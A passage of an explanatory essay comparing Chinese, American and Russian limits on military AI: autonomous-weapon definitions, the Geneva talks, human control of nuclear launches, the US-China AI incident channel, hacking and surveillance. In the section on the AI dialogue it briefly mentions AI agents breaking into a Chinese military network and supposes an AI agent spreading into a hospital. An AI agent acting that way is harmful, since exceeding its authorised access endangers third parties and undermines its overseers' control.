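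On the usual reading, a weapon must meet all five conditions before the ban applies, so the ban covers almost nothing an army might want. For example, a drone might patrol a strait for two hours and attack any ship it classifies as a warship, without human approval. If its operators can recall it, it does not count as unacceptable, because they can stop it. If they remove its radio, the ban still doesn't apply, because the drone attacks only ships it classifies as warships. Even a drone that attacked every ferry in the strait would fall outside the ban if it did not teach itself new abilities while operating.

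A weapon that met all five conditions would be useless to the PLA, since it could attack Chinese ships and nobody could stop it. The ban would also add very little to the laws of war, which already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

The same paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time and which comply with the laws of war. The patrol drone without a radio fits neither description, because nobody can suspend it but it does choose among targets. The paper leaves open which rules would apply to weapons that fit neither, probably including the version of Russia's V2U without a control link. Under Directive 3000.09, every version of the patrol drone would count as autonomous and need a senior review, which it might pass.

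So China's proposed ban would hardly limit the "unrestricted" military use of AI for which Jiang Bin, the Chinese defence ministry spokesman, condemned America in March 2026. In February, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, had signed a broader declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, testing and clear chains of command, but neither China nor the United States signed. The summit was the third in a series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. China had endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023 but not the second's more detailed document in 2024.

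### Russia, America and the Geneva talks

China seemed more willing than the United States to accept a treaty when the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relayed a Guardian report that China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were reluctant to accept binding rules, although American diplomats looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

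Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that its delegation had deliberately delayed the talks and had not acted in good faith. Russia has long said that existing humanitarian law is enough. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance when states last reviewed the convention, in 2021. In December 2024, only Belarus and North Korea joined it in voting against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia is also using the V2U in Ukraine, so a treaty could require it to give up a weapon it already has.

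Some of the American objections were close to Russia's. In September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). The resulting draft also had no rules on whether such weapons are predictable, reliable or traceable, and did not cover the use of AI to choose targets (a heise report in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*). These omissions matter more to armies today than a ban on weapons that nobody can stop, because a person could satisfy many rules on human control by approving an AI's list of targets without checking it.

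The conference gave experts two more years to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding, though the United States had asked for five years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate". Yet 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

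China risked little by being open to a treaty, because the convention works by consensus among 128 parties and Russia was almost certain to object. If negotiations begin, China can still press for its own narrow definition. Its position is still useful to countries that want stronger rules, since Beijing would find it awkward to reject in 2028 the kind of protocol it said it could support in 2026.

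### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi made the clearest joint promise about military AI in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary echoed the point. The promise is political, so neither government could take the other to court for breaking it.

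The wording covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. If an AI program rated an attack 97% certain and the president had six minutes to respond, he would still control the decision but would have almost no way to check the program. The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in 2022 that covers actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision. Congress stated in December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Russia has made no comparable public promise about AI, and as far as outsiders know, it still has Perimeter.

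Neither Washington nor Beijing would let foreign inspectors read its launch software, so nobody can verify the Lima promise directly. The two governments could instead describe to each other the steps between a warning and a launch, and say where a person must act. Either could lie, but a specific description would give the other side's intelligence agencies something to compare with exercises and intercepted messages. American agencies tracked the missiles in the Perimeter test of 1984, though they could not tell from the flights alone how much freedom the crew in the bunker had.

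### The AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet describes an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Trump said afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

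None of this restricts what either military may do, but the channel could still prevent a misunderstanding like the one that might have followed if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese military network in July. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

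Governments are more likely to use the channel to report a company's accident than a spy agency's. If an AI agent working for Chinese intelligence spread from an American ministry to a hospital, China could not report it without admitting the operation. Each side could check the other's honesty only when it had detected an incident itself. A government may also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

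Bessent told an American audience in November that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models and keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent gave two different accounts of what they agreed in a single interview, Lawder and Chiacu reported. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person.

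Those are very different limits. If a general orders an attack on a port and 500 drones then choose their own targets for six hours, a person has launched the operation, which meets Bessent's second description, but nobody has taken part in any decision to kill. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together so that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has said how compliance would be monitored or which operations count as major.

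### Hackers and police

Directive 3000.09 generally requires a senior review for an American drone that picks its own target, but it exempts cyber weapons, so it does not require one for an AI agent that chooses which server to attack. Other orders govern who may approve an attack on a foreign network, and the important ones are secret. In 2018 Trump gave the Pentagon more freedom to approve such operations without White House clearance. China and Russia have published nothing that would allow a comparison.

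A Chinese disclosure rule probably helps China's hackers. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report newly discovered security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and outside researchers believe the Ministry of State Security sees the reports. The United States has no equivalent rule giving its agencies access to every company's flaws. When American agencies discover a serious flaw themselves, they decide through an internal review whether to keep it secret or tell the manufacturer.

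All three states accepted a voluntary UN norm in 2015 against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. American officials have since accused China of hiding in American power and water networks, and Western governments blame Russia for cutting off electricity in Ukraine. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed hostile code in Russia's power grid. No separate published rule forbids using AI in these operations.

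Outsiders can check promises about hacking somewhat better than promises about weapons, because victims can detect intrusions. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported the following year that Chinese intrusions into companies had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun before the deal and China's military was reorganising at the time. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Evidence of a break-in seldom shows whether a person approved it.

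Surveillance at home is the clearest difference. American police and spies usually need a judge's approval to read a citizen's messages, although they can avoid this requirement by buying data. Trump's memorandum forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, so it does not prevent such purchases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties "lip service" (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

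Chinese law requires "strict approval procedures" before the police intercept communications in a criminal case, but the police approve the requests themselves, without a judge. Russian law requires a court order, but telephone and internet companies must install equipment that connects the FSB directly to their networks, so an officer can start listening without showing the order to anyone. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2015 that this system violated the right to privacy. In 2023, after Russia had left the European human rights convention, the court ruled against it again, over the use of facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester in the Moscow metro.

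### Who permits more

China and Russia clearly permit more surveillance of their own people than the United States does. This helps them repress dissent, and perhaps catch foreign spies, but gives their missiles and drones no direct advantage over American ones. The three countries' public rules on cyber operations are too sparse to rank them by how much they permit.

The United States has the most demanding published procedure for lethal force, and Russia has used a weapon in Ukraine that such a procedure might have delayed. China's orders to its units are unknown. Yet the United States claims more freedom abroad than China does, and it has much more recent experience of using AI to find targets. Antena 3 reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. The PLA has had no war that would show whether it would exercise comparable restraint.

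The United States' general nuclear policy is also more permissive than China's. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, while the United States and Russia keep that option. A government that intends only to retaliate has less need to decide quickly, and so less reason to automate the decision. But the Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide.

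### Rules in wartime

Most of these limits are orders or political promises, which a government at war could drop within a day. The understandings between China and the United States would matter most during a war between the two countries, which is also when they would be under the greatest strain.

Laws and courts last longer, but they can fail too. Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress changed the law to allow much of this kind of surveillance. An American AI surveillance system could expand just as quickly in a new emergency, though American newspapers and courts would be more likely than Chinese or Russian ones to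 expose it.

Limits last best when both sides gain from keeping them. During the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other's armies, partly because each expected the others to reply in kind. The United States held back although it had not ratified the treaty that banned the use of gas. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate. Human control over nuclear weapons has a similar chance of surviving, because an accidental launch could destroy the country that made the mistake. But an army that made a drone wait for approval over a jammed radio link would lose the drone, and both armies in Ukraine have already built drones that don't wait for approval.
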